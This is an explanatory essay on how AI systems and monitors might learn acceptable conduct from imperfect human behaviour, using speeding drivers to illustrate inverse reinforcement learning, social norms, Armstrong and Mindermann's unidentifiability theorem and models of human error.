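# Learning what people accept from imperfect human behaviour

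## What people do, what they approve of, and what a monitor has to learn

An AI system that works among people needs some idea of what they find acceptable. A self-driving car needs it to choose a speed, and a program that supervises other software needs it to decide when to raise an alarm. Nobody has written most of this knowledge down, so researchers try to have machines learn it from how people behave and how they judge one another's behaviour. But people make mistakes, believe false things and break rules on purpose, and the machine has to learn what is acceptable from data that includes all of this.

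Suppose most drivers do 58 km/h on a street with a posted limit of 50. A system watches the traffic through a roadside camera for a month and has to work out what speed is acceptable there. It could infer 50 from the sign or 58 from the traffic. The people who live on the street might instead accept 55 on a dry afternoon, but nothing over 40 when the school lets out. The street is fictional, but many real streets are like it. According to the official *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43% of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph (48 km/h) roads in free-flowing traffic in 2024, down from 51% in 2018.

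### The vocabulary of learning from behaviour

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation, the action an agent takes, or the probability of each action it might take. "On this street, in dry weather, drive at 58" could be part of a driver's policy. A *reward function* scores situations and actions by how much the agent values them. A driver's might add points for arriving early and subtract points for frightening a cyclist. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the usual mathematical setting, the Markov decision process. An agent in state s takes action a, receives the reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a. A discount factor β between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + ….

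Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and finds a good policy by trial and error. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead infers the reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) gives the standard statement of the problem, which is to determine the reward function that an actor is optimising, given measurements of the actor's behaviour over time. This formulation assumes that the behaviour is already optimal, although Ng and Russell also flagged suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) recounts.

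A *demonstrator* is a person whose behaviour the system learns from. The term is a poor fit for the drivers on the street, who aren't trying to show anybody how to drive. Even a willing teacher may not behave as IRL assumes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of making coffee while a robot watches. Making a cup efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot, because a good teacher would stop to explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are. A *monitor* is a system that judges whether observed conduct, human or machine, is acceptable, such as the one that receives the street camera's footage.

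A machine could simply copy what people do, which researchers call imitation learning, but inferring a reward function would prepare it better for new conditions. An imitator on the street would drive at 58. If the council narrowed the road or put in a crossing, the imitator would have little to go on, but a reward function that weighs time against danger would still apply. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

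The method works at scale on some problems. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers at Google used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Route choice is an easier case because hardly anyone minds which road a stranger takes home, so the traveller's own preferences are nearly all there is to learn. But other people care how fast drivers go. A perfect reconstruction of the drivers' reward function would describe what the drivers want, and the people trying to cross the road may want something else.

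### Norms, and the sign by the road

What those other people will tolerate depends on norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. Social pressure keeps these norms in place. A *sanction* is any expression of approval or disapproval of someone's conduct, from a raised eyebrow to a fine.

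Social psychologists distinguish between what most people do, which *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) calls the *descriptive norm*, and what people approve or disapprove of, which it calls the *injunctive norm*. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what they approve of. They can also differ, and an experiment in a hospital car park showed how much. Each of 139 visitors returned to their car to find a large handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby. The experimenters had either strewn the floor with litter or swept it clean. 41% of visitors dropped the handbill on the littered floor, compared with 11% on the clean floor. When an accomplice had just dropped a handbill in front of them, which drew their eyes to the floor, the figures were 54% and 6%.

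Cialdini and colleagues chose littering because earlier research showed that people widely disapprove of it. They did not ask these visitors for their views, but a dirty floor should not make people approve of littering more. A camera in the littered car park would have recorded almost four times as much littering as one in the clean car park, so a system that inferred approval from the footage would have got the injunctive norm badly wrong.

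Speeding shows the same split. In a survey across 39 countries reported by Pires et al. (2025), fewer than 5% of respondents considered unsafe behaviours such as speeding or drink-driving acceptable, but 37% to 47% of car drivers admitted to speeding in built-up areas. In Brake's *Let's talk about speed* (2023), a British road-safety survey of about 2,000 drivers, 92% agreed that speed limits are essential for safe roads, but 34% said they sometimes or often break them. Three-quarters said that as passengers they would ask a speeding driver to slow down, which would be a sanction if they actually did it.

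The injunctive norm on the street may vary with the circumstances rather than stay fixed at 50. The AAA Foundation (2026), an American road-safety research body, found that many drivers judge whether speeding is acceptable by how fast the traffic is moving, the state of the road, and what they think of their own skill and their car. Perhaps people condemn "speeding" when asked about it in a questionnaire but excuse many particular cases. If so, a system meant to learn the norm has to learn how the acceptable speed changes with the circumstances.

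A further question is whose approval counts. The British police lead for roads, quoted in Police Professional's *Drivers caught at up to 114mph on 30mph roads, RAC data reveals*, says a majority of drivers now believe there is a culture in which speeding is acceptable. This is a belief about other people, and a driver who holds it can still disapprove of speeding. The same person may therefore answer "is this acceptable to you?" and "is this acceptable around here?" differently.

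Written rules differ from both what people do and what they approve of. A written rule has a fixed text, and an authority can change it overnight. Many norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, have no written counterpart. Where a norm and a written rule both exist, the rule is not always stricter. In Brake's survey, 39% of drivers wanted the default limit in built-up areas cut from 30 mph to 20, so for some of them the law allows faster driving than they would.

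### Four reasons for doing 58

Suppose four cars pass the camera at 58.

One driver knows the speed limit and means to keep to it, but she is thinking about dinner and has pressed the accelerator too far without noticing. This is a *slip*, a failure to carry out a good intention. A second driver missed the sign behind a parked van and thinks the limit is 60. He is driving as he intends to, but he is acting on a *false belief*. A third driver commits a *deliberate violation*. He knows the limit and has looked at the speedometer, but he is late for work. The people on the pavement glare at him, and he would admit that they have a point.

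The fourth driver is keeping pace with a steady stream of cars on a clear, dry road. She also knows the limit, but the people who see her don't mind, and some would mind more if she braked to 50 and made the cars behind her bunch up. Her speeding is a *tolerated exception*, meaning that it breaks the rule but people accept it when they know the facts. Speeding to get an injured child to hospital would be another.

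A learner should discount slips, false beliefs and deliberate violations, because they do not change the norm. But a tolerated exception is part of the norm, so a learner that discounts it will learn the wrong norm. Real traffic contains all four kinds of behaviour. A European Commission report on speeding (2021) lists five main reasons why people drive too fast: matching the surrounding traffic, being in a hurry, enjoying speed, boredom, and not noticing. Hurry, enjoyment and boredom look like deliberate violations. Not noticing could be a slip or a false belief. Matching the traffic is the hardest to classify, because it may be a tolerated exception or a violation that many drivers commit at once.

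The camera log has the same entry for all four cars: 58 km/h, dry, ten past two. It doesn't record what each driver knew and intended, or how other people would take it, which is how the cases differ. More footage may not reveal these differences. A driver who brakes on seeing a speed camera may have caught her own slip, just realised what the limit is, or be a habitual speeder who doesn't want a fine. The overall pattern of speeds helps a little, because pure slips should scatter drivers on both sides of 50, so a peak at 58 suggests something more than carelessness. But a hidden sign could cause that peak, and so could a shared habit of breaking the limit by a little. Rawat and Rust review the general result that many different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour.

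Ordinary IRL methods resolve the ambiguity in favour of common behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the reward function that makes the observed data most probable, tends to give higher reward to frequent actions even when they are not the best ones. On the street it would tend to score 58 above 50. This distorts the *suboptimality gap*, which is the reward the best possible policy would obtain minus the reward the demonstrator's policy obtains. If the true reward peaks at 50, most drivers have a gap and the driver at 50 has none. An algorithm that puts the peak at 58 wrongly assigns a gap to the driver who keeps to the limit and none to those driving at 58.

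### How strict, and how reliable

People often set the goal for such systems as "human-level or better". This conflates how strict the norm is, meaning how much conduct it rules out, with how reliably the system meets it.

Suppose the typical driver on a street stays at or below 50 on 20 trips out of 100, and at or below 60 on 97 out of 100. A car that performs at human level then breaks the norm on 80 trips out of 100 if the norm is 50, but on only 3 if it is 60. We therefore can't infer a particular failure rate from "as good as a person" until somebody has settled what the norm is.

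A system meets the *human-level standard* if it complies with a norm as well as a typical person does, and the *better-than-typical standard* if it complies more reliably than that. People disagree about which standard to aim for, but both take the norm as given, and neither requires the system to hold a stricter norm than people hold. For example, if the norm is to stay under 60, a car that does so on 999 trips out of 1,000 is better than typical, while a car that keeps to 50 is following a different norm.

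The same confusion can make a monitor look better than it is. An engineer who lowers the alarm threshold from 60 to 51 will catch more cars, and may report that the monitor now detects more violations. It detects more only because more conduct now counts as a violation. With the threshold still at 60, a more reliable monitor would make fewer mistakes about which cars were above it, in rain and darkness as well as in good light.

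### Acting acceptably and judging others

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once a person adopts a norm, it guides their own behaviour and also serves as a standard for evaluating behaviour. Engineers often build a system for only one of these uses, and each use requires different information from the data.

A system that acts has to find one acceptable action, and it can often avoid doubtful cases. An automated car on a quiet night can drive at 50 without ever learning whether 58 would have been acceptable. Such a system also doesn't have to share the wishes it learns about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that infers from someone's morning routine that they want coffee should fetch it for them, not come to want coffee itself. Similarly, a car can learn that its owner is impatient and take that into account without driving impatiently.

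A monitor has no such freedom, because it has to judge whatever behaviour it observes, including cases that a cautious driver would have avoided. It needs a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, which a reward function doesn't supply on its own. A reward function may rank 50 above 58 and 58 above 75, which is enough for an acting system to pick the best speed, but the ranking doesn't show which speeds are acceptable. Somebody has to set the boundary, or the monitor has to learn it from another source. If the boundary is too strict, the monitor will flag the woman keeping pace with the traffic, and people will soon ignore it. If it is too lenient, the monitor will pass the man who is late for work, whose driving is the sort of conduct it was meant to catch. The reasons behind the conduct also matter more for a monitor than for an acting system. A slip is just noise in the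 acting system's training data, but a monitor may have to distinguish a slip from a deliberate violation before anyone can decide whether to respond with a reminder or a fine.

People can often recognise good conduct that they couldn't produce, which is one advantage judging has over acting. In The Gradient's example of a simulated figure learning to run, almost anyone can see whether it is running properly, even though hardly anyone could write the control signals that would make it do so. This matters most when the monitor watches machines. Twenty automated cars might travel nose to tail at gaps that no human driver could hold. Footage of human drivers would contain no example of this, but people on the pavement could still say whether they accept it.

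## Why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences

A month of footage would not be enough to tell the four drivers at 58 apart. A longer recording would improve predictions, and eventually a system might know what each driver would do on any road in any weather. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that even this knowledge would not determine what the drivers want.

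Suppose a driver does 58 on the street every day. She may want to get home without endangering anyone but underestimate how far a car travels at that speed before it stops. Or she may know the distance to the metre and accept the risk to save a few seconds. Her driving is identical in both cases, but a car that drives on her behalf should treat them differently. It should slow down if she has misjudged the distance, because 58 is then a mistake by her own standards. If she accepts the risk, slowing down would go against what she wants.

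### A person as a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, the process that turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. Together they produce the policy π, written p(R) = π. The observer knows only π, but knows all of it, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π, and the observer has to pick the right pair from all the compatible ones.

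In this scheme, slips and false beliefs come from the planner. The woman thinking about dinner and the man who missed the sign would both drive differently if their planners worked better. The man who is late for work and the woman keeping pace with the traffic are doing what they want, so their speeding comes from R. Even the right pair of planner and R would therefore not separate a deliberate violation from a tolerated exception, because that distinction depends on what other people think of the driving.

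By Theorem 1 of the paper, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. So the footage rules out no reward function. The driver at 58 may want to arrive early, arrive late, or collect speeding fines, and for each of these goals, some planner would have her drive at 58. By the same theorem, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function.

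Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it applies to the usual statistical approach. To judge how probable the driving is under a given R, a statistician has to average over the planners the driver might have, weighting each by how likely it is: P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p. The sum cannot be computed without the weights P(p). The paper treats this as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

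### Three absurd drivers

A slightly fuller policy for the driver would be to go 58 on a dry afternoon, 50 when a police car is in view, and 30 when the school lets out. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward pairs that fit any policy, including this one, but each describes her as a very strange person.

The *indifferent planner* produces the same policy whatever the reward function, and it is paired with a reward that is zero everywhere. On this account, the driver wants nothing and her driving is just a fixed routine. A machine that served her would have no reason to choose one speed over another.

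The *greedy planner* takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. It is paired with a reward function that gives 1 for doing exactly what the driver does in each situation and 0 for anything else. Under this pairing, the driver never makes a mistake. She drives at 58 in the dry and 50 near the police because she values those speeds for their own sake, and if she reverses into a bollard, that also counts as something she wanted.

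The *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its reward function is the previous one with the sign reversed, so she gets −1 for whatever she does. In this interpretation, she dislikes everything she does and always picks the worst action available, so a machine designed to satisfy her preferences would drive at any speed except the one she chose.

All three pairs reproduce the real woman's driving exactly. An engineer would reject them at once, but would need a reason other than their fit to the data.

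### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose an automated car has to drive for her anyway. Its *regret* is how much less expected reward its policy earns than the best possible policy would, measured by her true reward function. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a lower bound on regret for a machine that cannot trust its reward signal at all. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the bound to human behaviour, which they treat as a corrupted version of the ideal policy.

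The proof pairs every reward function with its mirror image. Suppose the car chooses between 50 and 58 on each trip. If the driver wants speed, 58 earns 1 point and 50 earns nothing, and if she wants the reverse, 50 earns the point. A car that always drives at 58 loses nothing if she wants speed and a full point per trip if she doesn't. A car that tosses a coin loses half a point on average either way. No policy has a better worst case, because any policy's regrets under the two reward functions add up to one point per trip. With more speeds and longer trips, they add up to the difference between the best and worst possible scores, which is the regret of the worst possible policy. So whatever the car does, its regret is at least half that large under some reward function that fits the footage. A later theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also gives one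 half when the set of candidate reward functions is wide enough, though it measures the loss as a share of the attainable value.

The bound is a worst case, and it allows for a driver who wants to be late just as much as for one who is in a hurry. An observer who thinks the odds are a million to one against the driver wanting to be late can expect to do far better than the bound. But the footage fits both drivers equally well, so those odds must come from what the observer assumed before watching it.

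### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The paper's main contribution is an argument that Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits the data, doesn't rule out the three absurd drivers. Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, which gets around many results of this kind.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. In any compatible pair, running p on R produces π, so a program for the pair becomes a program for π with one short addition. No program for a compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But the absurd pairs need only a few lines beyond a program for π. The greedy pair needs an instruction to score 1 when an action matches π and 0 otherwise, and a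 loop that picks the highest score. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs. All three absurd pairs are therefore close to the minimum length for a compatible pair.

The planner and reward function that a thoughtful person would ascribe to the driver can also both be reversed, so that the reward function is negated and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the reversed pair predicts the same driving. Its description is at most a few characters longer, but a machine that pursued the reversed reward function would work against the driver in everything.

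Theorem 1 and the regret bound have full proofs, but the claims about simplicity depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character 0. The paper proves that the absurd pairs are near the minimum complexity, and that the mirror image is about as simple as the original, only for languages that can express a few basic operations, such as reversing a planner, in short programs. It leaves to intuition how short those programs must be, and what makes a language "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. The paper also conjectures that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, but its argument for this is informal.

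The conjecture is also the easiest part to doubt. One argument for it is that the sensible pair must hold an enormous amount of detail. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A sensible planner would have to include the size of this effect for each product, and a reason why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But human behaviour is enormously detailed too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work through something like wants and biases. The sensible pair would then be about as short as any. Armstrong and Mindermann's better argument is that people disagree about what is rational, both between cultures and with their own earlier answers, which suggests that a sensible pair holds information that the behaviour doesn't. Even if the conjecture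 is false, the mirror image of the sensible pair remains. The two differ in length by only a few characters, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to help someone or work against them.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent driver, because her planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would rule out all three absurd drivers, but it could still allow a hybrid who is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

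### Why more streets do not help

IRL has older ambiguities, and more data can reduce the ones that matter. Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) divides them into two classes. *Representational* ambiguity arises because multiplying every reward by ten, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the best policy unchanged. It is harmless because the order of preference also stays the same. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because behaviour in one environment reveals only part of what a person cares about. If a driver does 58 on an empty street, an observer can't tell how much she cares about cyclists, but can find out by watching her on a street that has some. Amin and Singh show that if a learner can observe behaviour in any environment, the number of environments it needs to recover a reward function over d states, to within an error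 of ε, grows only with log(d/ε), so doubling the number of states adds a fixed number of environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity.

This remedy works when the driver acts optimally in every environment. Without that assumption, a driver who prefers to slow for cyclists can't be distinguished from one who has the opposite preferences and always acts against them, because both would slow for cyclists on every possible street.

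### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

A machine needs a *normative assumption* to choose between compatible pairs. In a post on normative assumptions and regret, Armstrong defines this as an assumption that distinguishes between pairs that lead to the same policy. It can be a higher prior probability for some pairs, or an extra update on seeing a certain kind of evidence. Observing behaviour cannot confirm or refute the assumption, because the pairs all lead to the same behaviour.

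The most common normative assumption is that people are fairly good at familiar tasks. IRL uses a strong version of this assumption when it treats demonstrators as optimal. Theorem 1 does not apply under either version, because its proof relies on a planner that ignores the reward function. Both versions also exclude the mirror image, who is as bad as possible at getting what she wants. This is a good reply to the theorem, provided that the assumption is true of the people concerned.

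In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much learning rewards from behaviour depends on assuming that demonstrators plan almost optimally. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator in small grid mazes. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or erratic. A neural network had to learn both how the demonstrators planned and what rewards they sought. When the researchers first trained the network to plan optimally and then let it adapt to the demonstrators, the rewards it inferred were good enough to earn 86.4% of the maximum on average. Without that initial training, the figure was 2.6% for every kind of demonstrator, which suggests that the inferred rewards held no information about any of them.

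Yet the network without the starting point was better at predicting behaviour. In new mazes with the walls moved, it predicted the perfect planner's moves 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the network that had inferred useful rewards. This shows that a system can get better at predicting behaviour while learning next to nothing about the preferences behind it. The demonstrators were simulated and mostly competent, so the experiment can't show how well the assumption fits people.

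Shah and colleagues also supplied the demonstrators' true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, so that the network could learn the planner first. This approach earned 89.5%. The equivalent on the street would be to watch drivers on errands whose purpose is already known.

Another normative assumption is that regret, in the everyday sense, marks a mistake. In Armstrong's post, somebody receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone. If expressions of regret are truthful, this person prefers the sword. That still doesn't establish that they are rational, because they might want the sword, want to lie about it, and bungle the lie. With repeated observations of how the person tries to get the sword, a preference for simpler explanations would start to help, making this story less and less plausible.

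But people also express regret out of politeness, or hide their regret about a present because the relative who chose it is in the room. A driver who says "I shouldn't have been going that fast" may mean it, or may just be trying to appease a police officer. Someone has to specify when to believe such statements, and a long list of exceptions brings back much of the complexity that the assumption was meant to remove.

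People also tend to agree about who is being irrational. Hardly anyone thinks that anchoring expresses a deep human value, or that the man who missed the sign wanted to break the limit. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people who agree on such judgements must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A machine could adopt those assumptions. They may not be true in any deeper sense, and Armstrong holds that they help define a person's reward function. People agree less in hard cases. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle of choice under risk. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

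### Asking the driver, or looking inside her head

Asking the driver what she wants does not avoid the problem, because her answers are behaviour too, and the policy π already includes everything she would ever say. Treating an answer as a report of her wishes is another normative assumption. It is often a good one, but not for a dishonest politician's speech.

The same is true of everything people have written about themselves. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes two possible outcomes. In the first, a few labelled examples, such as "the anchoring bias is a bias", are enough for a system to use psychology papers and novels as evidence of what people want. In the second, preferences and biases are too tangled in the brain for this to work, and reading the same papers only makes the system better at predicting what psychologists write. It then makes large errors wherever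 nobody has supplied labels, and greater intelligence doesn't help. Which outcome occurs is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

Looking inside the head has a similar limit. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when they are good or when they are poor. But this works only if the variable called "chance of winning" actually represents that chance, and neurons have no labels. In a companion post on *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong concludes that even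 complete knowledge of an agent's internal workings does not settle which part should be labelled "preferences". Internal evidence may well rule out some of the absurd drivers, but only if somebody first supplies enough labels.

### Why unlimited data leaves the hard part

Christiano makes a similar case without a theorem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks for any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thinks it is still wide open.

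Christiano argues that machine learning normally treats a more accurate model as a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person. To do better than the person, the machine has to know which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. This requires an error model, which describes how people go wrong, and Christiano calls it "the main affair". He doubts that writing down how people depart from rationality would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. He also does not expect much help from asking what the brain is built to optimise, since the most likely answer is reproductive success.

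He makes an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He thinks the approach would probably fail for a task like designing a city. A simple error model may therefore be enough for much of what an automated car has to learn, such as that a driver who drifts into the kerb didn't mean to. But it is much less likely to settle whether driving at 58 on the street is a mistake, because that depends on how the driver weighs her own time against other people's safety, and on whether she has judged the risk correctly.

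## Choosing a model of human error

An error model gives the probability of each action a person might take, for each reward function they might have. A system can use it to work out which reward functions make people's observed behaviour likely. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a system can't learn the error model from behaviour alone, so an engineer has to choose one.

### Mistakes as random noise

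The usual choice is the *Boltzmann-rational model*, in which people choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

π(a | s) ∝ e^(βQ(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in situation s and planning well afterwards. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls β the rationality constant. (This is not the discount factor, which was β in the first section and is γ from here on.) At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect choice. The formula also makes mistakes rarer the more reward they lose, which fits slips fairly well.

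Suppose ten drivers pass the camera on our street, seven at 58 and three at 50, and we consider only two hypotheses. Under hypothesis A, the drivers value the limit, with a reward of 1 for driving at 50 and 0 for driving at 58. Under hypothesis B, they value time, so the rewards are reversed. With β = 1, a driver picks the speed she prefers with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%, and the other speed about 27% of the time. Each driver at 58 therefore multiplies the odds in favour of B by e, or about 2.7, and each driver at 50 divides them by the same amount. Together, the ten drivers multiply the odds in favour of B by e⁴, or about 55.

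Now suppose that 80% of the choices are inattentive. An inattentive driver follows the car in front or the feel of the road, and drives at 58 70% of the time, whatever she values. The other 20% of choices follow the Boltzmann formula as before. The chance of seeing a driver at 58 is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.27, or 61%, if drivers value the limit, and 71% if they value time. The two hypotheses predict nearly the same traffic, so the odds in favour of B fall to about 1.2 to 1.

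More data can widen the gap between the conclusions drawn from the two error models, even when the arithmetic is correct. If 62 drivers out of 100 drive at 58, a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that they value time, at odds of about 26 billion to 1. A learner that allows for inattention concludes that they value the limit, at odds of about 5 to 1, because the attentive drivers must be pulling the share who drive at 58 down from 70%.

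Changing β affects only how confident the first learner is. With β = 0.1 the original ten drivers' choices favour B by 1.5 to 1, and with β = 2 by about 3,000 to 1, but no positive β makes them favour A. In the Boltzmann model the better action is always the more common one, so a learner using it can never conclude that most people are making the same mistake.

### Systematic bias

People often do make the same mistakes. Chan and colleagues describe a range of biases in a common form by altering the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a situation for someone who plans perfectly:

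V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the situations s′ that might come next, and P gives their probabilities. A perfect planner works out the sum for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Changing one part of the equation produces a model of a person with one bias.

| Part of the equation | Change | A driver with this bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Replace it with an average that favours better actions | Usually picks the better speed, but not always (Boltzmann noise) |
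| Probabilities P | Exaggerate the likeliest outcomes | Treats a road that is probably clear as certainly clear (illusion of control) |
| Probabilities P | Tilt them towards good outcomes | Underrates the chance that a child will step out (optimism) |
| Reward r | Give losses extra weight | Minds a fine more than she would enjoy winning the same sum (loss aversion) |
| Sum of present and future reward | Count the peak instead of the total | Judges a trip by its best moment (duration neglect) |
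| Discount factor γ | Lower it, or stop planning after a few steps | Speeds up towards a red light (myopia) |
| Discount factor γ | Discount the near future steeply and the far future gently | Resolves every day to slow down tomorrow (hyperbolic discounting) |

Chan and colleagues simulated people with these biases instead of recruiting volunteers. An experimenter can't control how short-sighted a volunteer is. Nobody knows a volunteer's true reward function either, so there would be no correct answer to compare the inference with.

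The simulated people acted in three kinds of environment: twenty small random worlds, each with ten states and two actions; a 5 × 5 grid of ice with holes and two prizes, where one move in five went astray; and a driving simulator in which a car had to merge between two others. In the two simpler kinds, the learner calculated the exact probability of every candidate reward function from the observed behaviour. Its score was the *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so confident errors were penalised most.

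When the learner assumed that biased people were Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be worse than its prior, the probabilities it held before seeing any behaviour. For example, suppose the ten drivers value the limit but most are inattentive. A learner that ignores the traffic and gives each hypothesis a probability of one half has a log loss of 0.69, while one that assumes Boltzmann noise gives the truth a probability of about 1 in 56, for a log loss of 4.0. Chan and colleagues give a similar example from the grid. A short-sighted person walks to the nearer prize because the other is too far off to enter their plans, and the learner infers that the nearer prize is worth nearly as much as the farther one, or more.

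When the learner knew the bias, biased people were often more informative than perfectly rational ones, whom the researchers had expected to be the easiest to learn from. In the random worlds, every bias except loss aversion made people more informative at some strength. The merging task shows why. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges into the gap whether she cares a lot about speed or only a little, so her driving reveals almost nothing. The learner's uncertainty over four candidate reward functions fell by only 0.004 out of a possible 1.386. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if she cares little about speed, but if she cares a lot she leaves the road to overtake the car in front. In her case the uncertainty fell by 0.696, about half of the total.

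Noise can be informative in the same way. A Boltzmann-rational driver who prefers to drive at 50 strays from that speed more often when her preference is weak, so her error rate shows how much the limit matters to her. A perfectly rational driver with the same preference always drives at 50, so her behaviour doesn't show how strong the preference is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments perfectly rational behaviour carries no information about the reward function, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely.

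However, the learner needs a precise model of people's bias to learn more from them than from rational people. A less accurate model can still beat the Boltzmann assumption. Learners that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did so, as did one that mistook one form of myopia for another. But each simulated person had a single bias that exactly matched one of the equations, whereas real people have a mixture of biases, including some that nobody has described yet. The experiments therefore show how much a good error model could add, but not whether anyone can build one for real drivers.

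### False beliefs about how the world works

A driver who underestimates her stopping distance may brake too late, but at the right moment for the car she thinks she is driving. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) model such mistakes by assuming that a person acts almost optimally, with a little noise, given their beliefs about how the world works. In the Bellman equation, those beliefs replace the true probabilities P. The method covers only beliefs about what actions do, so explaining the mistake of the man who missed the speed limit sign would require a similar model for beliefs about rules.

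If the system tries to learn the beliefs and the reward function together, it faces the ambiguity described in the previous section. Reddy and colleagues therefore begin with tasks whose reward function they know. On a test track, for example, an instructor could ask drivers to stop at a painted line. If they keep overshooting it, the system can work out the stopping distance that would have made their braking about right, and use it to interpret their driving elsewhere. The system needs several tasks with different goals, because with only one it could explain any behaviour by assuming that the driver thinks every action leads to the goal.

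Reddy and colleagues tested their method on simulated people in a grid. Standard IRL failed to learn these people's reward functions when it assumed that they understood how the grid worked, but succeeded when it used the beliefs that the new method had inferred from known tasks. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach.

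Twelve real people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. They played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the method inferred that they were playing as if the game were slower than it was. A program then helped them by working out where a player expected a thruster to take the craft and choosing the action that would actually take it there. With this help, the players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

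The study gives only indirect evidence that false beliefs explain some human errors, because nobody could compare the inferred beliefs with what the players believed. The help also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have made the game easier even if the inferred beliefs were wrong. The models of belief in the continuous tasks had at most seven adjustable parameters, probably far fewer than a driver's beliefs about a busy street would require.

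Reddy and colleagues' model also assumes that beliefs stay the same over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several error models, including this one, treat a person's policy as fixed even though people learn. Someone who has just moved to the street may drive differently after a month, once she knows where the children cross. A system that pools all her trips may attribute the early ones to a preference she never had.

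### Facts missing from the record

In other cases the person is right and the record is incomplete. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, ordinary IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

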